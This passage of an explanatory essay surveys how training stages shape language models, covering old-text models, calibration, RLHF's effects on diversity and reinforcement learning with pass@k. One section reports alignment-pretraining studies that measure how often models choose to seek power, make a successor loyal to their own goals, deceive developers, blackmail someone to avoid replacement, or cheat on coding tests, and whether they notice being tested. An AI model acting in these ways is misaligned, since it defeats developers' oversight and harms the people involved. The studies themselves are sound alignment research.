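Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data can't be essential to instruction tuning, because GPT-3 dates from 2020 and InstructGPT from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Forums and exercises are harder to rule out, since any large sample of the web contains them.

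### Instruction data in mid-training

The developers of the OLMo models publish their training data, so anyone can check what they added and when. They pretrained OLMo 2 on one mixture of text, then switched to a specialised one, Dolmino Mix 1124, for the final phase. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this late mixture significantly improved scores on many benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (2025) is just as open about the intermediate stages of the next generation. Researchers who want a base model without the late additions can therefore start from an earlier checkpoint, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did.

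Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, give exact amounts for a smaller pipeline. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. Mid-training then added 25 billion tokens of long web documents, 24 billion of higher-quality text, and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions with answers, which they included to familiarize the models with the tests' format. The questions make up only 0.2% of the total tokens but are more than a thousand times the size of LIMA's training set.

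Without such practice, a model may have learned a fact long before it can use it in a particular format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a model became competent at open questions after 85,000 steps of pretraining and at ordinary multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but at a negated form of multiple choice only after 868,000. It couldn't verify statements competently until the third stage of pretraining, which dealt with long documents. A test that used only statement verification would have missed what the earlier checkpoints had already learned.

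In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues coined the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge about a benchmark's task during training. The term covers practice on similar questions, but not training on the test questions themselves. They argued that different amounts of practice can make one family of models look more capable than another, and that researchers should fine-tune all models on the same task data before comparing them. Tice and colleagues cite this work to support giving all their models the same multiple-choice practice.

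Mid-training also makes the meaning of the superficial alignment hypothesis less clear. Suppose a developer moves a million instructions with answers from post-training to mid-training. If mid-training counts as pretraining, the hypothesis looks better supported, because more of the model's ability comes from pretraining and less fine-tuning is needed, even though the model has learned the same things from the same examples. A fairer test would use a base model trained on no deliberate instruction data and on as few as possible of the instructions and answers that happen to appear in web text.

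### Two models trained on old text

Models trained only on historical documents come closest to this. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) pretrained Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

Levine and colleagues made their own instruction data for Talkie because ready-made data would have given the model modern facts and a modern idea of what an assistant is. They used old reference works with a regular structure, such as cookbooks, encyclopedias, and manuals of etiquette and letter-writing. In a cookbook, the name of a dish can serve as a request and the recipe as the response.

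After fine-tuning Talkie on these pairs, they gave it machine-written prompts and trained it by direct preference optimisation, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging its answers. On other prompts, the judge's average rating for instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned Talkie again on selected conversations between it and a second Claude model.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. Its 54 billion tokens of text are meant to date from 1700 to 1913, and nearly 98% of them come from books in Harvard's library collections. For the tuning data, a program discarded any response containing a word that wasn't in the old passage it was based on, apart from function words such as "the" and "thou".

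The tuning data comes in two sets. The first follows LIMA and has 1,000 responses that a language model judge ranked highly. Claude Opus wrote an instruction to fit each response, and people reviewed the results. The second has 30 dialogues, half from catechisms and literary works and half from British parliamentary debates.

To build the second set, Luo and colleagues used the first set in reverse to fine-tune TypewriterLM to write a question for a given answer. They then had it write questions for a much larger collection of old responses, and a language model judge removed the incoherent pairs, leaving 287,860. The method is a variant of self-instruct, in which a model generates its own training examples.

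### How well the old-text models follow instructions

Luo and colleagues compared both versions of TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, a model half the size whose tuning data included responses that modern language models had written freely. GPT-4o-mini chose the better response to each of 376 AlpacaEval requests that a model with only historical knowledge could plausibly answer. The LIMA-style version won 46.5% of its comparisons, and the self-instruct version, tuned on 280 times as many examples, won 42.0%. Similarly, adding more examples of the same kind had brought no improvement in the LIMA experiments.

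The larger set seems to have helped more on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules that software can check. On the 263 prompts that suited a historical model, the self-instruct version did not differ significantly from the tuned Talkie on three of four measures, while the LIMA-style version was significantly worse than Talkie on all four. Neither version differed significantly from GPT-1900.

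The scores were low, though. Under strict marking, Talkie followed 22.6% of the individual instructions and GPT-1900 followed 15.4%. Even the network that Vergara-Browne and colleagues started from random weights scored in this range on the full test, though the prompts differed.

Tuning made a larger difference to questions about history. Luo and colleagues described an event and asked the model what it was and in what year it took place. These are the percentages of good answers about events from before each model's cutoff date:

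| Model | Correct year and further detail | Some correct detail |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| Talkie, tuned | 34.5 | 53.3 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| TypewriterLM, LIMA-style | 3.6 | 20.5 |
| TypewriterLM, self-instruct | 6.2 | 20.3 |

The tuned Talkie gave twelve times as many fully correct answers as the base model. Much of this gain probably came from eliciting knowledge the base model already had, since its training text covered these events but did little to make it respond to a question with an answer. Some facts may also have come from the encyclopedias in the tuning data or from the conversations with Claude.

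A different way of measuring knowledge gave the opposite result. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models gave more probability to an answer from a historical text than to wrong or anachronistic alternatives. On questions of knowledge and inference, the base Talkie did so 44.0% of the time and the tuned version 25.1%. On questions that required filling a gap in a passage, the scores were similar, at 39.5% and 37.4%. Tuning may have shifted Talkie towards longer, chattier answers and so made the wording of the old reference books less probable. A researcher who used only one of these measures would conclude either that tuning had brought out Talkie's knowledge or that tuning had damaged it, depending on the measure.

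People can hold a conversation with the tuned Talkie. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), some of the 240 participants chatted with it and then predicted its moral judgements. The study made prediction the main task partly because Talkie stays less coherent in long conversations than larger current models.

### How modern text could have leaked in

Modern assistants still influenced both models. Talkie's training made the answers Claude preferred more likely, and an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in lists after this stage, like a modern chatbot. TypewriterLM's rule about old words applies to the responses but not to the instructions, which Claude wrote for the first set. Claude also influenced the second set somewhat, because TypewriterLM learned to write questions from Claude's examples. Language model judges chose which pairs to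 keep, so both sets reflect a modern idea of a good answer.

Some of the old-text models' weakness at following instructions may also come from text garbled in scanning, rather than from a lack of examples. Text-recognition systems built on modern language models sometimes insert modern facts into old pages, so for Talkie, Levine and colleagues used conventional software, which makes many mistakes. In their experiments, models learned from its output only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

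Wrong dates also let some modern documents into the training data. Library catalogues sometimes date a periodical by its first volume, so a filter for old publications can admit a recent issue. TypewriterLM learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and Luo and colleagues traced this to a series on mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

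These leaks seem to be rare. When Luo and colleagues asked about events after the cutoff dates, the tuned Talkie gave some correct detail in 0.9% of cases and the versions of TypewriterLM in at most 0.6%. The documents the researchers traced were printed volumes from libraries, which are very unlikely to contain chatbot transcripts. But a test of historical facts can't detect every kind of leak. A page of gardening questions from 1995 could teach a model to answer questions even if the page mentions nothing that happened after 1913.

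If the leaks are as small as they appear, a model doesn't need web forums or chatbot transcripts in pretraining to learn a basic form of instruction following. It may still need other text in which people ask for things and get them, and old books contain plenty of it. A catechism is a series of questions and answers, and a letter-writing manual pairs situations with suitable letters. TypewriterLM's pretraining text also includes parliamentary debates and the proceedings of London's Central Criminal Court, both full of questions and replies. To find out whether a model needs such text, researchers would have to remove as much of it as possible and pretrain again on the rest.

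A comparison with web text would be easier. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation as Talkie, and talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers it for controlled comparisons. If the web model followed instructions much better than Talkie after the same tuning, the web's questions and answers would be a likely reason, though cleaner text would be another.

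### Pretraining on text about AI

Pretraining text also describes how AI systems behave. Novels and films feature machines that turn on their makers, and safety researchers write about models that deceive people. If Marks and colleagues are right that post-training refines a character learned in pretraining, this text could affect what kind of assistant a model becomes.

Tice and colleagues tested this by changing the text about AI in their models' training data. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions that each describe an AI in a difficult situation and offer two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to either the developers' goals or its own. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety, other language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation. These included news reports, science fiction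 and textbook chapters, and the AI in them chose either the good action or the bad one. The remaining questions were based on textbooks and had no matching documents.

They pretrained four models. One got ordinary text, and another got text without most discussion of AI, which meant replacing 9.3% of the pretraining data. The last two got ordinary text plus about 1% of documents in which the AI behaved badly or well. These are the percentages of questions on which each base model chose the bad action:

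| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The good documents had a large effect and it carried over to questions without matching documents. The evidence that stories about bad AI make a model worse is weaker. Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders of the two answers, so a model that chose at random, or always chose the first answer, would score 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% may mean only that the model lost a slight preference for the good action, and there was no rise on the textbook questions.

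They then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with good documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text. So a small share of the pretraining text still made a large difference after far more fine-tuning than LIMA used. But the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test covered an AI seeking power or deceiving its developers. Post-training aimed at those problems might have closed more of the gap.

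Post-training also changed which models behaved worse. Afterwards, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of that behaviour. If so, a base model's behaviour isn't enough to predict how it will behave after fine-tuning.

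The documents also work when added late. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout, in about ten times the quantity. Among the base models, late documents had a larger effect than early ones. Adding the good documents lowered average scores on capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points but left instruction following almost unchanged. Adding them did not prevent emergent misalignment. Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers couldn't repeat it to see how much the results vary by chance.

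### OpenAI's test on a larger scale

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same idea with a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Korbak and colleagues made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, trained another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and left the third unchanged. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, without any safety training.

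On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. On seven other chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad documents did not differ consistently. The version trained on good documents did better in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the version trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both did at least as well as the version without extra documents on all seven tests. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as attempting impossible coding problems without cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

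OpenAI suggests that any discussion of good and bad AI behaviour may make the subject more salient to a model, whether the stories end well or badly. That would explain why both kinds of document helped on the chat tests. Another possibility raised in the post is that the documents made the models better at noticing when someone was testing them.

The reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents on the tests that least resembled them. As this training went on, behaviour improved on every chat test except the one about blackmail, although the training rewarded only success at reasoning tasks. Pretraining text may therefore influence an assistant's character but lose that influence under heavy reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues did not use. The amount of text may also matter, since they used about 5.5 billion tokens of good documents in the model that had them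 throughout training, sixteen times as many as OpenAI used.

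## How models behave before and after human feedback

To find out what human feedback adds, researchers need to compare a model just before that stage with the same model just after it. Many well-known comparisons start from the base model instead, so they measure the combined effect of instruction fine-tuning and human feedback. Comparisons that isolate human feedback suggest that it makes a model produce answers that judges prefer, sometimes with less variety. They also suggest that instruction fine-tuning causes some of the overconfidence that people usually attribute to RLHF.

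### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI tested GPT-4's base model and the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 is an old model now, but the result is still striking because the training that turned a text predictor into a commercial assistant hardly changed how many questions it got right.

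Multiple-choice questions suit a base model especially well, though, because a page of exam questions often continues with the answers. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for free-response questions, because its way of sampling answers probably favours a model that follows instructions. Comparisons of InstructGPT with GPT-3 had a similar problem. The exam result is good evidence that RLHF taught GPT-4 little of what multiple-choice exams test, but it isn't evidence about essays or long proofs. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains directly on problems with checkable answers.

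GPT-4 did improve after RLHF on TruthfulQA, a test with tempting false answers such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, but the RLHF model was much better. The base model may have contained the correct information and still predicted the saying, because people write it so often. When Chen and colleagues tested Llama-2 13B, URIAL's prompt alone produced more than half of the chat model's gain on TruthfulQA. But OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of GPT-4's gain could also come from training on the test questions.

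### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, a model that gives its chosen answer a probability of 80% on each of 100 multiple-choice questions is calibrated if about 80 of those answers are right, and overconfident if only 60 are. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that the base model was highly calibrated and that post-training made it much less calibrated.

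The pretraining loss favours calibration. Take questions with two possible answers, where the more likely answer turns out to be right 70% of the time. A model that gives this answer probability $q$ has an average loss of

$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is 0.76 when $q$ is 90% and reaches its minimum, 0.61, when $q$ is 70%. Suppose instead that training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, or $0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest when $q$ is 100%. A KL penalty limits how far training moves the model towards certainty, but the model still ends up overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing.

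In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to answers in ordinary sentences. They sampled several answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not.

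Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining can correct a model's confidence in an answer such as "Paris" only if the model can tell, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give that answer. This is much harder when the answer depends on a long calculation. In a study that let the tuned model reason but made the base model answer at once, an effect of reasoning could therefore look like an effect of fine-tuning.

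The lost calibration may be easy to recover. A quick experiment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that models trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. Temperature divides the model's scores for the possible tokens before they become probabilities. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 99% into 86%, and 90% into 71%. It never changes which option is more likely. If one setting works across several tests, the model must still be giving higher probabilities to answers that are more likely to be right, and training has mostly exaggerated the differences. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning could do damage that temperature can't repair.

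### Which stage harms calibration

The loss of calibration is well documented. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites four earlier papers that found it. But the results for GPT-4 compare the model before and after all of post-training, so they can't show that human feedback caused the loss.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured the stages separately and found that instruction fine-tuning made calibration worse. The harm grew with longer training and was greater when machine-written training data differed too much from natural text. LoRA, which changes far fewer parameters, reduced the harm. Three passes of RLHF after instruction fine-tuning made no significant difference. RLHF might still harm a model that is well calibrated beforehand, but it usually follows instruction fine-tuning, when calibration is already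 poor and has little room to get worse.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) seems to point the other way. It started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and compared three methods of training it further on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, the method used in instruction fine-tuning, restored good calibration. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the model barely got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one stayed at about 81%.

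These results are compatible if the effect of supervised fine-tuning on calibration depends mainly on the training examples. The next-token loss favours calibration on the training text. In the 2026 experiment, that text came from the seven benchmark tasks used for testing, and included exercises in which the model judged its own answers. The 2023 experiment used Alpaca's general requests and answers, which contain no information about when the model is likely to be wrong.

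The chat format also affects a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own response than when the user supplies it. Two researchers could therefore measure different amounts of overconfidence in the same tuned model by putting the answer in different parts of the conversation. Base models usually have no separate user and assistant roles.

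### New inputs and variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) directly tests what RLHF adds to supervised fine-tuning. It compares a version of LLaMA 7B that had only supervised fine-tuning on example answers with one that had RLHF after that. It also tests best-of-16 sampling, in which the supervised model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. Best-of-16 uses the human preferences without changing the language model's weights, so it helps to separate the effect of having a reward model from the effect of training the language model with it.

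The first task was to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers trained the models on about 120,000 posts with summaries and the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. They tested the models on other Reddit posts and on news articles, with GPT-4 judging each summary against a human-written one. Best-of-16 did best on both, followed by RLHF and then supervised fine-tuning. All three did worse on news articles than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts.

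Best-of-16 chose only among summaries from the supervised model, so that model could already write summaries at least as good as the RLHF model's within 16 attempts, though not reliably. This is strong evidence that RLHF elicited an existing ability on this task. The reward model also agreed with people's choices almost as often on news (71.6%) as on Reddit (75.8%).

On general instructions, RLHF beat both supervised fine-tuning and best-of-16 sampling. Its advantage was clearest on the test that differed most from the training data, which used instructions with several steps that build on one another. RLHF's performance dropped much less there than supervised fine-tuning's did. On an easier set of new instructions, performance dropped about the same amount for every method, although RLHF's win rate against the supervised model rose by about 3.5 points. Sixteen samples were not enough to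 match RLHF on these tests, but more might have been, so we can't tell from these results whether RLHF taught the model something new about following several steps.

RLHF also made the summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording, in meaning, and in whether their sentences contradicted one another. RLHF greatly reduced variety in wording and meaning but had no noticeable effect on contradiction. When the researchers compared summaries of different posts, using one summary of each, the RLHF model's were slightly more alike than the supervised model's, which suggests that RLHF had also moved the model towards a common style. Best-of-16 summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the supervised model's, so using a reward model doesn't in itself cause this effect.

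Kirk and colleagues' often-cited evidence that RLHF makes language models' output less varied comes from summaries. In first tests on general instructions, they found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect their measures are at fault, because these suit short texts and depend on length, and RLHF models tend to write longer answers. They may be right, but the study still leaves the effect on ordinary chat untested.

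A later paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, followed a series of models through a controlled training pipeline. It found that supervised and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether one measures next-token probabilities or finished answers. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, explains mathematically why reinforcement learning tends to reinforce the outputs a model already produces.

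When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, the summaries became both worse and less varied, even though a larger penalty should preserve more of the supervised model's variety. A large enough penalty must leave the supervised model almost unchanged, so variety has to rise again at some point. Perhaps the penalties they tried were too small to reach that point, or training stopped well short of the best solution to its objective.

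### Adding a small model's fine-tuning to a large model

Larger assistants are usually better, but their developers have scaled up both pretraining and fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell which one helped. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, found a way to vary them separately. They take the change that fine-tuning made to a small model's log-probabilities and add it to those of a large base model. For a request $x$, the answer so far $y_{<t}$ and a possible next token $y_t$, the combined model has

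$$\log \tilde\pi(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}^{\text{large}}(y_t) + \big[\log \pi_{\text{tuned}}^{\text{small}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}^{\text{small}}(y_t)\big] - \log Z$$

where every probability is conditional on $x$ and $y_{<t}$, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so if fine-tuning doubled a token's probability in the small model, the combined model doubles that token's weight in the large one.

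Their example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model knows to answer with a place but not which place. The large base model knows the facts but might give his year of birth instead. With invented percentages, the calculation goes like this:

| Possible answer | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Small tuned ÷ small base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
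| The year | 60 | 50 | 2 | 0.04 | 3 |
| Paris (correct) | 30 | 25 | 49 | 1.96 | 73 |
| A wrong city | 10 | 25 | 49 | 1.96 | 24 |

The small model's fine-tuning removes the year, and the large model's knowledge favours Paris.

Mitchell and colleagues tried this with three families of models, Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the large ones between 33 and 180 billion. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and measured its helpfulness by estimating how likely a critical user would be to find it satisfactory. On average, a large base model with a small model's fine-tuning achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that the large tuned model had over the small tuned model. A small base model with a large model's fine-tuning mostly improved in helpfulness.

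The results fit the view that facts come from pretraining and helpful behaviour from fine-tuning, but the formula doesn't establish that division. With models of the same size, the base terms cancel and the formula reproduces the tuned model exactly, whatever fine-tuning did. Even if fine-tuning had taught the model a thousand new facts, the formula would put them all in the term meant to represent behaviour. It is more informative that a small model's change works on a large model, because the change can't depend much on details that only the small model has. Fine-tuning a larger model also produced a more helpful change, even when that change was added to a small base model. If fine-tuning only selected a format, one would expect the small model to learn it nearly as well.

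The combined model's probabilities were close to the small tuned model's for most tokens and very different for a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the large changes was in the number of calories. Lin and colleagues had found that fine-tuning mostly changes stylistic words, but here the larger base model changed a factual one.

When GPT-4 checked 100 answers for factual errors, it agreed with human raters only 61% of the time about whether an answer had any. The researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. At that rate, GPT-4 would still have been wrong about at least 9 of the 100 answers. It was probably a better judge than the hurried human raters, but it made enough errors that small differences in factual accuracy deserve little weight.

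These averages also don't isolate the effect of human feedback, because only one of the three families, Llama-2, had tuned models that had gone through RLHF. The others had learned from conversations with chatbots. Mitchell and colleagues studied preference training alone. They used direct preference optimisation to make two versions of Llama-2 7B, one trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and the other on judgements of harmlessness. By adding the two changes in different proportions, they could move smoothly between more helpful and less harmful answers without further training. So at least some effects of human feedback behave like adjustable shifts in a model's probabilities.

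### Comparing every stage of one model

Researchers can follow an open model through each stage of training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning with random rewards to three successive versions of Olmo 3: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after direct preference optimisation. They hypothesised that each earlier stage makes the model's next-token choices less random, and so harder for meaningless rewards to disrupt. If so, a stage may change how a model responds to later training even when it hardly changes the model's test scores.

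Scores at each stage also depend on the grader. Talkie's rating for instruction following rose after preference training, but Claude supplied both the preferences and the ratings, so some of the gain may come from Talkie matching Claude's preferences. Grader bias is also a concern in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4o favored chatty answers. Tests with checkable answers avoid this problem but may miss most of what people value in an assistant.

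Training on practice questions can also lead researchers to credit a gain to the wrong stage. OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, so the base model had practised grade-school word problems before post-training began. Researchers could apply Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' remedy here too, by giving the base, instruction-tuned and RLHF versions of a model the same short practice before testing them. This would work for mathematics or multiple-choice scores but not for calibration, because the practice could repair the damage that the researchers wanted to measure.

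## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses no human feedback, but it allows a sharper test of whether training adds an ability. Because a program checks each answer, researchers can sample hundreds of answers from a base model and count how often it succeeds. On standard mathematics and coding tests, this training has mostly made open models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. On invented tasks, it has also taught models to combine skills in ways they almost never managed before, but only when they had some chance of finding a correct answer during training.

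### What pass@k measures

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 0.01, at least one of 256 attempts succeeds about 92% of the time.

A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so which of two models scores higher can change as $k$ grows. For example, a base model might solve each problem on 5% of attempts, while a trained model solves three quarters of the problems on 80% of attempts and never solves the rest. With a single attempt per problem, the trained model scores 60% and the base model 5%. With 28 attempts, the base model is slightly ahead. With 256, it solves nearly every problem, while the trained model is still at 75%.

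In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers draw $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that include a correct one. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate is 1 if any answer was right and 0 otherwise, so one lucky answer can change a problem's result from 0 to 1.

### Base models catch up on standard tests

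Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions of each trained by reinforcement learning. Another group had trained these versions on GSM8K and MATH problems, without instruction fine-tuning first. The six tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems.

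The trained models scored higher on a single attempt, but as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on all six tests. On one test, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. Two other trained models, known for strong results on AIME24, initially led by nearly 30 points on that test but also lost their lead as $k$ rose.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding and in mathematics problems with pictures. Those experiments started from models that already had some post-training, so they show only what reinforcement learning added to that earlier training.

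The trained models also solved few problems that the base models missed. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of recent coding problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model reasoned in new ways by measuring how predictable its answers were under the base model. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The trained model's answers were about as predictable as the base model's more typical answers. But the test covered only two problems, and a decisive step that is improbable under the base model can have little effect on an average over tokens. A single token with a one-in-a-million probability would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token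 answer by only about 1.4%.

In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem, eight in this case, and gives each answer a score based on its reward $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight answers include a correct one.

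These are the percentages of problems solved, on 821 similar problems kept out of training and on MATH500, a sample of the MATH benchmark:

| Training steps | Similar problems, pass@1 | Similar problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

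Reinforcement learning nearly tripled single-attempt accuracy on the similar problems but lowered pass@256 by 5 points. This is good evidence that the training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. But in Yue and colleagues' main comparison of six algorithms, all six trained models scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model on MATH500 at $k=256$, and three also scored marginally higher on the similar problems. Those gaps are too small to show new ability, but they don't fit the summary that base models consistently score higher at large $k$.

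A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained instead on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and stronger model, scored well above its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that training on a stronger model's answers can introduce new ways of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning doesn't.

### Lucky guesses, the choice of k and short training

A model can get the right answer by bad reasoning, and a large $k$ gives it many chances to do so. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

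To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with accuracy above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, the base and trained models each solved 25 such problems. The base model gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. For AIME24, they first removed problems the base model could sometimes get right without reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had valid reasoning for five of the six cases they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. So the base model's successes aren't mostly luck, but these numbers are too small to show that it can solve more competition problems than the trained model. The coding results are more convincing, since a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all its tests.

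The choice of $k$ is harder to settle. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any answer, but reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run. Still, succeeding once in 1,024 attempts isn't the same as having the ability. A model that is right once in 1,000 tries is of little use to someone who needs a single answer and can't check it. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues make the related objection that the catching-up result holds only on tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@k. On MATH500, for example, the base model's pass@256 is 96.2%, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

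The runs may also have been too short. Yue and colleagues stopped their own after 450 steps, and a coding model they tested had trained for 832. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can find strategies that a base model doesn't produce even with extensive sampling. Length alone probably isn't enough, because pass@256 kept falling as Yue and colleagues trained for longer. The ProRL method also uses a wide range of tasks, a KL penalty on distance from a reference model, and periodic resets of that reference model. Any of these could explain its gains, if they are real, but the penalty is unlikely to explain them by itself, since a small one made pass@128 much lower in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

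### Reinforcement learning on pretraining checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, got the opposite result by starting reinforcement learning much earlier. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained the checkpoints on grade-school problems. Some went straight to reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer. Others first had supervised fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem.

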